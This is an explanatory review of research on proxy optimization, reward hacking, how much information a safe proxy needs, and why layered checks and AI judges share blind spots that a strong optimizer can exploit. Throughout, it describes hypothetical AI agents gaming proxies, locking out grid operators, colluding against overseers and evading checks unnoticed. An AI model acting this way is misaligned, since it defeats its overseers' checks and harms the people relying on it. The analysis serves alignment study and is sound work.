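Defenders can also hope that effort spent on measured qualities will improve unmeasured ones. Wang and Huang give the example of careful reasoning, which makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so coherence improves even if developers measure only accuracy. They argue that this overlap reduces the neglect of unmeasured qualities but doesn't end it unless all of them are perfectly tied to the measured ones.

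How much protection this gives depends on the kind of tie. Suppose a fast program has to be fairly simple, so maintainability can never fall below half the level of speed. Then, even if maintainability isn't measured, an agent that maximizes speed and accuracy ends with a true value of about 8.40, almost the same as at the start.

A statistical correlation between a proxy and true value is a much weaker link. Shops with loyal customers tend to get more repeat purchases, but a shop that maximizes repeat purchases could lock people into contracts they hate. Neth points out that the theorem also covers this case, because the proof requires only that the proxy rise with the features it includes. If true value and the proxy compete for resources, maximizing the proxy drives true value to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated beforehand.

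*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each trained system. In three of the four environments the correlation was positive, and reward hacking still happened. The correlation was lower for fully trained systems than for early ones, but it was still high. A correlation between runs doesn't measure the average level of true reward, so it would stay the same if a system lost 50 points of true reward on every run.

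*Correlated Proxies* describes a robot that waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The proxy tracks the true reward under ordinary behaviour, but training on the proxy alone cut the true reward from 5.86 to 2.35. In the pandemic simulation described earlier, the proxy omitted the political cost of lockdown decisions.

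Missing features can be described as errors in the proxy. Maier and colleagues also note that such errors do the most harm when they have heavier tails than the goal. An unmeasured feature with a very low floor can produce very large errors, which is why the floor matters so much in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

Since no single proxy is safe, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training an AI against every plausible proxy that is sufficiently correlated with the true reward, so developers don't have to list the missing features one at a time. The method is equivalent to optimizing with a penalty, which makes it more like a limit on the optimizer than a complete list of measures. Its protection also depends on the true reward being as closely correlated with the proxies as the developers assume.

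### A list that keeps growing

Developers may also find that the number of things to measure grows faster than they can add measures. Wang and Huang argue that this happens when an agent gets more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, namely whether the agent uses it properly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the output of a database query is suitable for the email that the agent then sends. With T tools, if a fraction α of the pairs interact, the number of qualities is at least

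T + α · T(T − 1)/2

Suppose a fifth of the pairs of tools interact and the developers write two checks for every tool. With 10 tools, they have 20 checks for 19 qualities. With 100 tools, they have 200 checks for 1,090 qualities, so coverage falls from 100% to about 18%. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools.

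A single rule against sending customer data outside the company covers every pair of tools that could leak it. Broad constraints like this can keep up with a growing set of tools much better than tests of individual combinations can. The preceding argument doesn't account for them because it assumes that every quality needs its own check and that each check takes some minimum effort.

Wang and Huang also reject replacing all these checks with one overall score, arguing that a single number gives the agent feedback in only one dimension. However, the sum of speed, accuracy and maintainability is also a single number, and maximizing it gives the best possible program. The score has to respond to every feature, and at roughly the right rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy that includes every feature can still fail if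 it trades them off at the wrong rates.

Neth objects that a whole set of proxies can omit something nobody can measure. This objection applies however many proxies there are. Developers might add a hundred measures of a chatbot's effect on its users without any of them showing whether people are gradually losing the ability to think for themselves.

Developers can sometimes protect a feature without measuring it, by limiting how low it can fall. If the coding agent had no permission to change the parts of the program that keep maintainability at 2 or above, it would end with a true value of 8.64, the same as if the developers had measured maintainability and required at least a 2. Backups protect customer data in this way, and spending limits protect a company's savings. These protections cover only what people thought to put out of the agent's reach, but they work even if nobody notices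 the agent doing harm.

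## How much information a safe set of measures must carry

A proxy score can include every feature people care about and still be wrong about particular outcomes. In 2026, two groups of researchers asked how much error a proxy can contain before it becomes dangerous to maximize. Marklund and colleagues work out how many bits of information about the true objective a safe proxy needs, and Cross and colleagues work out how many states of the world it can be wrong about.

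### Bits in a proxy

Marklund and colleagues measure the information in a proxy by its mutual information with the true objective, which is the average amount by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about it. If eight candidates for the true objective are equally likely and the proxy narrows them to two, the mutual information is 2 bits.

They prove that developers who convey their wishes in a message of fixed length need at least this many bits. If the length can vary, the average can be slightly lower, by at most about 23 bits when the requirement is 4 million. The message can consist of code, written principles or human ratings. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit. A reward model that learns about people's wishes only from 100,000 such choices therefore contains at most 100,000 bits about those wishes, however large the model is.

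The theorems concern a single reward function, but Marklund and colleagues note that it can combine unit tests, human feedback and written principles. This suggests that the theorems also cover some defences with several proxies, though they don't draw that inference themselves. If every check looks only at outcomes, and a rule such as taking the lowest score combines the results into one number, that number is a single proxy. Most constraints fit too, since the rule can give the worst possible score to any outcome that breaks one. Combining scores can't create information, so the combined score contains no more bits than the developers used to specify all the checks.

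Ten checks of 40,000 bits each therefore supply at most 400,000 bits. Three reward models trained on the same 100,000 choices still supply at most 100,000 bits in total. Extra checks help if they add new information, but the total has to be large enough.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference points so that they can say how much information is enough. The upper one is V₀, the score of the best uninformed policy. The lower one, the primordial value, is the best expected true score that a very capable agent can reach by maximizing a reward function chosen without knowledge of the environment or people's wishes.

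The two can differ greatly. A robot whose policy is an untrained neural network only falls over, but a superintelligent robot whose reward function is an untrained network would do all it could to reach whatever states the network happened to score highly, and these might look nothing like the present world. True scores range from −1 to 1. Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be close to zero and V₀ to be well above it, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety level set between these two values.

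A follow-up paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), revised both reference points. The upper one becomes the value people get if nobody deploys an agent. The lower one is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a world that jumps to a random state at every step. A robot that knocks over a vase scores only slightly below the upper point. The scale measures how much of the benefit of past human activity the agent undoes. It doesn't extend to what a malicious agent could do, because the concern is harm as a by-product of some other goal.

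### The bound and where it comes from

The theorem also uses attainability, the highest probability with which an agent that fully understands its environment can bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. An outcome here is a complete record of what happens, which for a coding agent includes every prompt, piece of data and log entry.

Theorem 1 assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that what people want is independent of what is attainable. If an agent that maximizes the proxy is to reach the safety level s on average, then

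information ≥ (1/p) · [s · log₂(s/u) + (1 − s) · log₂((1 − s)/(1 − u))]

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The uninformed level u is the primordial value plus half the corresponding standard deviation of the true score. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability s and one that lands heads with probability u.

Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a special case in which every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, and every outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. This is equivalent to sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups and drawing one group to be the attainable outcomes. The agent sees the drawn group and picks the outcome in it with the highest proxy score.

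The developers write the proxy before the draw, so they have to prepare for every group. Pointing to a safe outcome in one group takes about 10 bits, since only one in a thousand is safe. Pointing to one that is safe half the time takes about 4 bits. With a million groups, the proxy needs about 4 million bits, though it would need only 4 if the developers could wait for the draw.

### Putting numbers in

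Four million bits is half a megabyte, about the size of a novel in plain text. Collecting that much information from pairwise choices would take at least four million choices, which is expensive but possible for a large company. The theorem is therefore only a minor obstacle at a safety level of 0.5, an uninformed level of 0.001 and an attainability of one in a million. The requirement grows as follows for other values, with the safety level still at 0.5.

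| Uninformed level | Attainability of 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 MB | 0.5 GB | 500 TB |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 MB | 1.1 GB | 1,100 TB |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.4 MB | 2.4 GB | 2,400 TB |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 21 MB | 21 GB | 21,000 TB |

The amount of information required depends far more on attainability than on the uninformed level. If attainability is a thousand times smaller, the measures must carry a thousand times more information, but even an uninformed level of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ raises the requirement only about fortyfold.

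How many bits are too many depends on where they come from. The computer scientist Aran Nayebi has proved separate lower bounds on what alignment requires. In the discussion of a summary of that work, *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, a commenter estimated the text used to train a language model at about 10¹⁵ bits. The commenter argued that if human values can be worked out from that text, developers only have to point the model to them. Nayebi replied that the bits are still necessary, wherever they come from. The commenter agreed, but said that some bits are much easier to get than others.

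This also applies to Marklund and colleagues' bound, which counts all information about the true objective, including what a model learns from books. Most of the 10¹⁵ bits are unrelated to human values, so the figure is a loose upper limit. With an uninformed level of 0.001, the required information exceeds this limit once attainability falls below about four in 10¹⁵.

Marklund and colleagues think the amount of information a safe proxy would actually need is prohibitive. They say that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes. Because any particular outcome is unlikely to be attainable, the proxy would also need a contingency plan listing perhaps millions or billions of alternatives.

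It is doubtful that the measures must carry terabytes of information. The expression in square brackets depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, singling out a safe one takes about 10 bits, even if every outcome's record fills a terabyte. It would take a terabyte only if the fraction of outcomes that are safe were a decimal with about 2.4 trillion zeros after the point. Safe outcomes might be that rare among random strings of log data, but the uninformed level describes a capable agent with an arbitrary goal, and some arbitrary goals require little more than leaving the world alone.

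The claim about attainability is much more plausible. Suppose a year's record for the electricity grid includes fifty events that the agent can't influence, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. Then no complete record has an attainability above 2⁻⁵⁰, and the requirement rises to about 560 terabytes, more than four times the estimate for the training text.

### When similar outcomes have similar value

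In real preferences, the values of similar outcomes are related, and people can usually judge a new case by its resemblance to old ones. Treating outcomes as independent ignores this. In the example of the fifty coin tosses, learning that one record was safe would reveal nothing about another that differed in a single toss.

Theorem 2 allows for some resemblance between outcomes by grouping them into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same value, and the values of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. If one cell contains all the records that differ from one another only in the fifty tosses, and the agent can always reach that cell, the requirement falls from 560 terabytes to about 4 bits.

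Marklund and colleagues argue that generalization won't help this much. They consider a deterministic environment in which either all the outcomes in a cell are attainable or none are. Reaching the cell is then no easier than reaching a particular outcome in it, so the requirement doesn't fall. But if a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the requirement is about 6 bits. The result depends almost entirely on whether the outcomes in a cell are attainable together or independently.

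Large cells are easier to reach, but they can mix outcomes of different value. A capable agent can almost always reach the cell "the grid ran for a year without a blackout", but that cell includes years in which the agent prevented blackouts by locking out the human operators. Separating those years from the good ones takes smaller cells, which are harder to reach. So the bound is small if a few broad, easily reached categories capture what people care about, and large if almost every detail matters in its own way. Marklund and colleagues leave the cases in between to future work.

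*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) found a similar contrast in a model where the AI is cooperative. A person and an AI exchange messages until their estimates of an objective differ by at most ε, with a probability above 1 − δ. If their prior beliefs differ, the number of messages grows with D, the number of possible states of the task. A task with fifty yes-or-no facts has about 10¹⁵ states. If their prior beliefs are the same, about 1/(δε²) messages are enough, whatever the size of D, according to an earlier result by Scott Aaronson. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about a thousand messages, up to a constant factor. So what an AI shares with people before they instruct it can matter more than the instructions.

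Theorem 1's other assumption, that what is attainable is unrelated to what people want, also looks too strong. In their follow-up, Marklund and colleagues point out that people have shaped the world to suit themselves, and that evolution adapted people to the world, so that they want things it already has, such as oxygen. Outcomes close to the present are therefore likely to be both attainable and fairly good, and an AI could learn this by observing the world.

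### One wrong state

Cross and colleagues ask whether a proxy could still be catastrophic if training guarantees some similarity between an AI's values and people's. They don't need values to be independent. In their strictest sense, a proxy is catastrophic if expected human value falls to the lowest possible level as optimizing power grows without limit, whatever method the optimizer uses and wherever it starts.

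Their simplest world has a finite number of states, |X|, each with a value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the proxy gives the wrong value to at most a fraction β of them. If people don't rate any state a perfect 1 and don't rate all states equally, a catastrophic proxy exists if and only if

β ≥ 1/|X|

One wrong state is enough. The proof changes only the worst state's score, raising it to 1. For example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

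| Setting | Human value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four settings, but an AI that maximizes it crashes the trains. A guarantee that β is below 1/4 would exclude this proxy and every other proxy that isn't exactly right.

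The condition is looser if some states are perfect. Provided that people use at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy then exists if and only if

β ≥ (number of perfect states + 1)/|X|

Suppose people and the proxy both rated the setting in which the two trains go straight at 1 instead of 0.9. The proxy would then rank this setting equal to the crash. To be catastrophic, it would also have to underrate the perfect setting, which makes two errors out of four. But if the proxy only overrated the crash, some optimizers would still choose it, so passing this test is a weak form of safety.

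Ten such junctions have 20 switches and 1,048,576 settings. To exclude every catastrophic proxy, developers would have to be sure that every setting was scored correctly. If they tested 100,000 settings at random, they would miss a single wrong score about 90% of the time. As with Gans's three answers, taking the lower of two proxies' scores would remove the error unless both proxies had it.

### Narrow spikes and wrong exchange rates

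A second model replaces the list of states with a continuous space of n dimensions. Developers sample states to guarantee that the probability of the proxy being off by more than a tolerance α is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy always exists, however small α and β are. They construct one by adding a narrow spike to the true values at the worst state, which raises that state's score to 1. A matching dip elsewhere keeps the proxy on the same scale from 0 to 1. If the spike and dip are narrow enough, sampling almost never lands on them, but a strong enough optimizer finds the spike.

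In a space with many dimensions, the spike can take up a tiny fraction of the volume without being very narrow. In ten dimensions, a region one-tenth as wide as the space in every direction fills only one ten-billionth of it.

Limiting the largest error would work much better than limiting how often errors occur. Suppose the proxy is never off by more than α. It can overrate the state it scores highest by at most α and underrate the best state by at most α, so maximizing the proxy loses at most 2α of true value. With α = 0.05, the AI would lose at most a tenth of the scale. Cross's informal account, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, acknowledges that a condition of this kind excludes the worst proxies, but argues that developers can't realistically guarantee it, since large errors in even a very small region can violate it.

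A third model builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. Its proxy always rewards more of every feature people care about, but may trade the features off at different rates than people do. Optimizing such a proxy leads to a point where improving one feature requires reducing another. Cross and colleagues prove that some such proxy leads to an outcome worth η or less to people if and only if at least one of these points is worth η or less to them. For example, a restaurant AI rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve as many meals as possible.

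The coding agent that divides 24 hours among speed, accuracy and maintainability shows how large the error in the rates has to be before the agent makes the program worse. The starting program is worth 8.4, and the best possible program is worth 9. If the proxy weights speed twice as heavily as it should, the agent's final program is worth 8.75. At three times the right weight, it is worth 8.37, slightly less than the starting program, and at ten times it is worth 6.32. The worst proxy of this kind leads to a program worth 4.46, the same as measuring speed alone.

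This is somewhat reassuring for defenders, because moderate errors do little harm and no error in the weights reduces the program to zero. Cross and colleagues find that a proxy containing every feature can lead to the worst state only if that state is at least as good as every other state in some respect. They consider this possible but unnatural.

### Whether training would produce such a proxy

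These results show that catastrophic proxies exist, not that developers are likely to end up with one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. It would be odd for a model to learn, by accident, a spike exactly on the worst possible state.

An error can also do harm when it isn't in the worst place. Suppose a proxy for the ten junctions is right about 99% of the settings and gives random scores to the rest, about 10,500 of them. One of those random scores will almost certainly be the highest, so the AI will effectively choose a random setting. Only about 6% of settings cause no crash at any of the ten junctions, so maximizing this proxy would cause a crash about 94% of the time, though seldom the worst possible result.

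This calculation links the two groups' work. Scattered errors lead a strong optimizer to something like a random state, so the result depends on how bad random states are, which Marklund and colleagues' primordial value measures.

Training errors aren't scattered at random. A model that has learned that trains shouldn't collide is likely to give low scores to nearly all crashes, including ones that nobody tested. Its remaining errors would follow some pattern, which may or may not be harmless. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that a shortcut that fits most of the training examples may be simpler for a model to learn than the intended objective with all its special cases. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more ordinary route, in which a reward function gives slight credit to something useful only as a means, and optimizing that function leads to severe misalignment.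 For example, raters who like to see an AI agent gather resources for a task might teach it to value the resources for their own sake.

The probability of catastrophe is difficult to estimate, even under the natural assumption that training favours simpler proxies. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* notes that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the proxies, and that the choice of language can make the probability arbitrarily high or low. The language would have to match the actual biases of a particular training method, and nobody has yet found one that does.

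### Assumptions that developers can change

Both sets of results assume unlimited optimization, but weaker optimization can give better outcomes. Suppose the crash at the single junction starts with a probability of 1% and the other three settings with 33% each. An optimizer of power k multiplies each probability by exp(k · proxy value) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Expected human value is 0.66 at k = 0, rises to 0.81 at k = 10 and falls to 0.16 at k = 50. This is the pattern behind Goldilocks' Law. With ten junctions and one overrated combination of settings, a 0.01-quantilizer that starts from random settings would choose that combination less than once in ten thousand attempts. Cross and colleagues recommend designs of this kind.

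Marklund and colleagues' special case needs 4 million bits instead of 4 only because the developers fix the proxy in advance, so feedback along the way could help a lot. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent that can ask for help can earn high reward in an unfamiliar environment where some mistakes are permanent, and need less help over time. The proof assumes that what the agent learns about one situation carries over to similar ones, which Theorem 1 rules out. The agent also has to ask before it acts, and the helper has to know the answer.

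The bound covers only objectives that judge outcomes. Marklund and colleagues contrast these with objectives that judge actions directly, such as training an AI to imitate what people do. Suppose developers want an agent to leave the grid's software alone. If they reward it whenever the code stays the same, a very capable agent might lock out every engineer to secure its reward. Giving the agent no permission to act avoids this problem. Such a restriction takes very few bits to state, and it makes some outcomes unattainable because people consider them bad, which violates the assumption that attainability and value are independent.

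Nayebi's proposal for corrigible AI relies on rules about actions, and gives four safety objectives absolute priority over the task. In the comments on *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, Nayebi explains that each objective tests only the next step. The agent can satisfy the first by waiting for human approval, and the fourth tests whether an action is reversible compared with doing nothing. None of this requires a description of everything people value. A commenter accepted the mathematics but pointed out that developers would still have to build an AI that considers only the next step when it applies these tests, and doesn't plan ahead to get around them.

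## Whether checks fail independently once something searches against them

If ten checks each missed one bad strategy in ten and failed independently, all ten would miss the same strategy only once in ten billion. An optimizer that tried a trillion bad strategies would then find about 100 that pass every check. With thirteen checks, the expected number would fall to 0.1. Designers could offset a search ten times as large by adding just one more check, so the critics' point that capable systems consider vastly more strategies would be a much weaker objection.

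But if one bad strategy in a million falls into a gap that every check shares, about a million of the trillion get through, and adding more checks with the same gap doesn't lower that number. Ordinary testing probably wouldn't reveal the gap, because the gap adds only about 0.00001 to the correlation between any two checks' misses.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the same ten checks to explain why layers of protection are attractive. It also gives the opposite extreme, in which ten checks that always fail together are no better than one. Real checks lie somewhere in between, and the dispute depends on how often they fail together.

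### Cases that are hard for everyone

Checks can share failures even if their designers never communicate, because some cases are hard for everyone. The software researchers Eckhardt and Lee modelled this in the 1980s, and Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their model to AI systems that write code and AI systems that check it. For two checks, the model gives

share missed by both = (miss rate of first) × (miss rate of second) + covariance

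The covariance is positive when the strategies that the first check tends to miss are also the ones that the second tends to miss.

For example, suppose nine-tenths of bad strategies are easy to catch and the rest are hard. If each check misses 1% of the easy ones and 91% of the hard ones, it misses 10% overall. But nearly everything that gets past the first check is hard, so the second check misses 83% of it. Ten such checks together miss about 4% of bad strategies, and getting that down to one in ten billion would take about 220 checks.

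*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Engineers had hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to qualify, and all 27 then ran on a million random inputs.

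Six of the programs never failed, and the others each failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. Students who had never met made the same mistakes. For instance, four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers off.

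About half the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest one possible explanation, that testing catches the faults peculiar to a single program and leaves the ones that many programs share. If that is right, developers who improve their checks one at a time may end up with better checks whose remaining gaps are more alike.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs and did not mean that voting never works. Algirdas Avižienis, who helped invent the voting method, and several of his former students argued that better development practice could make failures independent.

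Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected. The failures clustered in two of the specification's fifteen conditions, where many programs calculated the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them.

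Voting still helped. Out of a million inputs, a single program failed on 387 on average and a group of three on 131, while the worst result fell from 10,469 failures for a single program to 419 for a group. But the gain was far smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently, in which case groups of three would have averaged about 0.3 failures. Failures in the worst group would also be easy to find, since someone trying random inputs would have a 95% chance of hitting one within about 7,000 attempts.

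### Mistakes that AI models share

Developers increasingly use AI models to check other AI models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of 130 models on multiple-choice tests. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even though the analysis compared only models from different developers and allowed for the agreement that accurate models would reach by chance. In a separate experiment, AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

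*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend across several hundred models. In nearly every pair, when both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Pairs of accurate models did this most often.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) later tested AI judges directly by asking them which of two answers was better. On one benchmark, the most capable judges were more accurate than open-weight ones (models that anyone can download), but they shared more of the errors they still made. Using different companies' models did not reduce the correlation between errors, which averaged 0.42 between top judges from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini judges. The pattern was less uniform on a second benchmark, where the Gemini judges' errors were about as correlated as those of the open-weight judges. Gorbett,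 Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, cite another estimate, that a panel of nine top judges carries about two votes' worth of independent information.

The figure is even higher in forecasting. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

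Some evidence goes against the idea that stronger models fail more alike. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, and the strongest models failed in more distinctive ways than the weak ones. The kind of task may explain the difference, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, while a program can go wrong in thousands of ways.

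Even so, the failures were far from independent. When five programs voted, reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced. The overlap was greatest on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Critics can point out that an optimizer searching for loopholes would try these cases.

Most of these studies compare models two at a time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that such comparisons can't determine how often a whole group fails at once. For example, if three checks each miss half of all bad strategies and no two of them are correlated, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from zero to a quarter.

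Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on a set of mathematics questions. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the questions, over twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. That is only 17 questions, and a mistake in the answer key would look like a failure by every model. But because all 67 failed on the same questions, no vote or other method of choosing among their answers could have been right more than 94.8% of the time.

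### Seven alignment techniques compared

Dung and Mai ask whether whole approaches to alignment share their weaknesses. They consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique.
- Jumps: AI capabilities advance suddenly or reach extreme levels.
- Deception: models begin pretending to be aligned early in their development.
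- Collusion: AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
- Spillover: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in general.
- Judging: evaluating work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalization: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it might fail |
|---|---|---|
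| Human feedback (RLHF) | People rate outputs, and training favours what they prefer | Jumps, deception, spillover, judging, generalization |
| AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI following written principles does the rating | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A strong model learns from a weaker supervisor | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge | Jumps, collusion, spillover, judging, generalization; cost unclear |
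| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalization |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; jumps and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results | Cost, generalization |

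The three techniques that fit most easily into current training (the first three rows) have almost the same weaknesses, so combining them adds much less protection than combining three techniques with different weaknesses would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Deception might defeat representation engineering, but debate could expose it, and representation engineering avoids four of debate's five weaknesses. Generalization is the only weakness that could defeat both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining the two, though they knew of no highly capable general system that used debate.

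These entries are judgements that Dung and Mai reached by argument, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. Their own discussion makes some entries debatable. The table lists neither deception nor collusion as a problem for iterated amplification, but they write that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. Two techniques that share a condition might fail in the same circumstances, but they could still fail on different strategies. Techniques that share no condition in the table could also fail together for a reason it doesn't list.

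### What a search does to combined defences

In the experiments on code and models, nobody chose the test cases to defeat the checks, but researchers in image recognition have done this. In the 2010s, some researchers proposed many ways to protect classifiers against image changes too small to see, and others soon defeated most of these defences.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations of weak defences to see whether any added up to a strong one. The first compared a classifier's outputs on an image with its outputs on two simplified versions, and flagged the image if they differed too much. The second was an ensemble of specialist classifiers. The third combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately.

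In its designers' tests, the first combination told altered images from normal ones with 99.74% accuracy, but those tests used attacks that took no account of the defence. When He and colleagues designed attacks with the defence in mind, they beat each of its two simplifying methods on at least 99% of images, and the complete detector was not much stronger than the better method alone. To beat the third combination, an attacker had to alter an image only slightly more than to beat the strongest of its three detectors.

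Florian Tramèr and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had defeated thirteen newer defences, including some that combined several models. In 2024, researchers still listed image classifiers and language models among systems that fail badly on hostile inputs.

Researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games by using a kind of position that amateurs can easily learn to handle. It did so even though Go seems a more promising place to build a robust system, since the best programs far surpass people and an opponent can make only legal moves. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later tested three defences against such opponents.

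One defence, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to train the program on the troublesome positions. Another was to alternate attack and defence for nine rounds, training the program against each new opponent. The table gives results for both. Search per move is roughly the number of positions the program examines before it plays, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 positions per move.

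| Defence | Opponent | Program's search per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on known positions, December 2023 | Trained against this version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known positions, May 2024 | Trained against this version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Trained afresh | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | From the last round | 65,536 | 42% |

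After nine rounds, the fixes let the program beat every opponent from the earlier rounds nearly all the time. But the fresh opponent beat it with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the original one, much as Arbital's account of nearest unblocked strategies would predict.

The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer. The new program had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. If so, checks that look different may also share a blind spot because they learned in the same way.

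The last column of the table shows that the defended programs lost less often when they searched more, so the defences did make reliable attacks harder to find. Tseng and colleagues tested each defence separately, so we don't know how a program with all three would have done. A program built today might also do better.

### How far the comparison with attackers goes

The attackers in these experiments meant to win, and they had advantages that an AI agent at work may lack. The attacks by He and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the defence, and the Go opponents could query the program's network without limit. Attackers could also fail any number of times without consequences, whereas an agent whose patch fails a company's checks may attract attention. If each failed attempt had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, an agent that needed a thousand attempts would have about a 1 in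 23,000 chance of going unnoticed.

Training is much closer to the experiments. The system being trained gets many attempts and a score for each, and nobody investigates every low score. It can learn an exploit without intending to, because training reinforces whatever scored well, including exploits found by chance. But training searches for high scores, whereas the attackers searched for failures. If ordinary work earns the maximum score, as it can with a well-placed threshold, there is much less pressure towards the exploit.

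In other ways, the experiments favoured the defences. The image attackers had to keep each picture almost unchanged, and the Go opponents had to follow the rules of Go. An AI agent with access to a company's systems has far more options. It may also work out how a check behaves from general knowledge, without testing it.

### Making checks fail differently

A new check is most valuable if it covers part of the gap that the others share. With a shared gap of one in a million, a million of the trillion bad strategies got through. Adding a check that catches 90% of the strategies in the gap reduces this to 100,000, while any number of additional checks with the same gap would still let the full million through. Reducing the expected number to 0.1 would take seven checks that each catch 90% and fail independently of one another inside the gap.

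The easiest way to look for checks that fail independently is to mix AI models, and there is evidence that this helps. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, five programs from the same model captured only 24% of the gain that independence would have brought, compared with 44% for programs from different models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that a top judge and an open-weight judge share fewer errors than two judges of the same kind. The mixed panels didn't always give the most accurate majority vote, though, because adding variety can mean including weaker judges.

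Gorbett and colleagues measured this trade-off by having pairs of models judge true and false claims. In one test, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models' judgements it rose slightly. Their formula for the share that both accept, when the models separately accept shares p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, is

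p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims, reducing the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while keeping ρ at 0.36 lowers it to 2.0%. For ordinary errors, developers may gain more from making checks more accurate than from making them more varied. Average error rates matter less against a strong optimizer, because it needs to find only one strategy that every check misses.

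Gorbett and colleagues compared models' written answers with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. The probes did reduce the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted, from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate.

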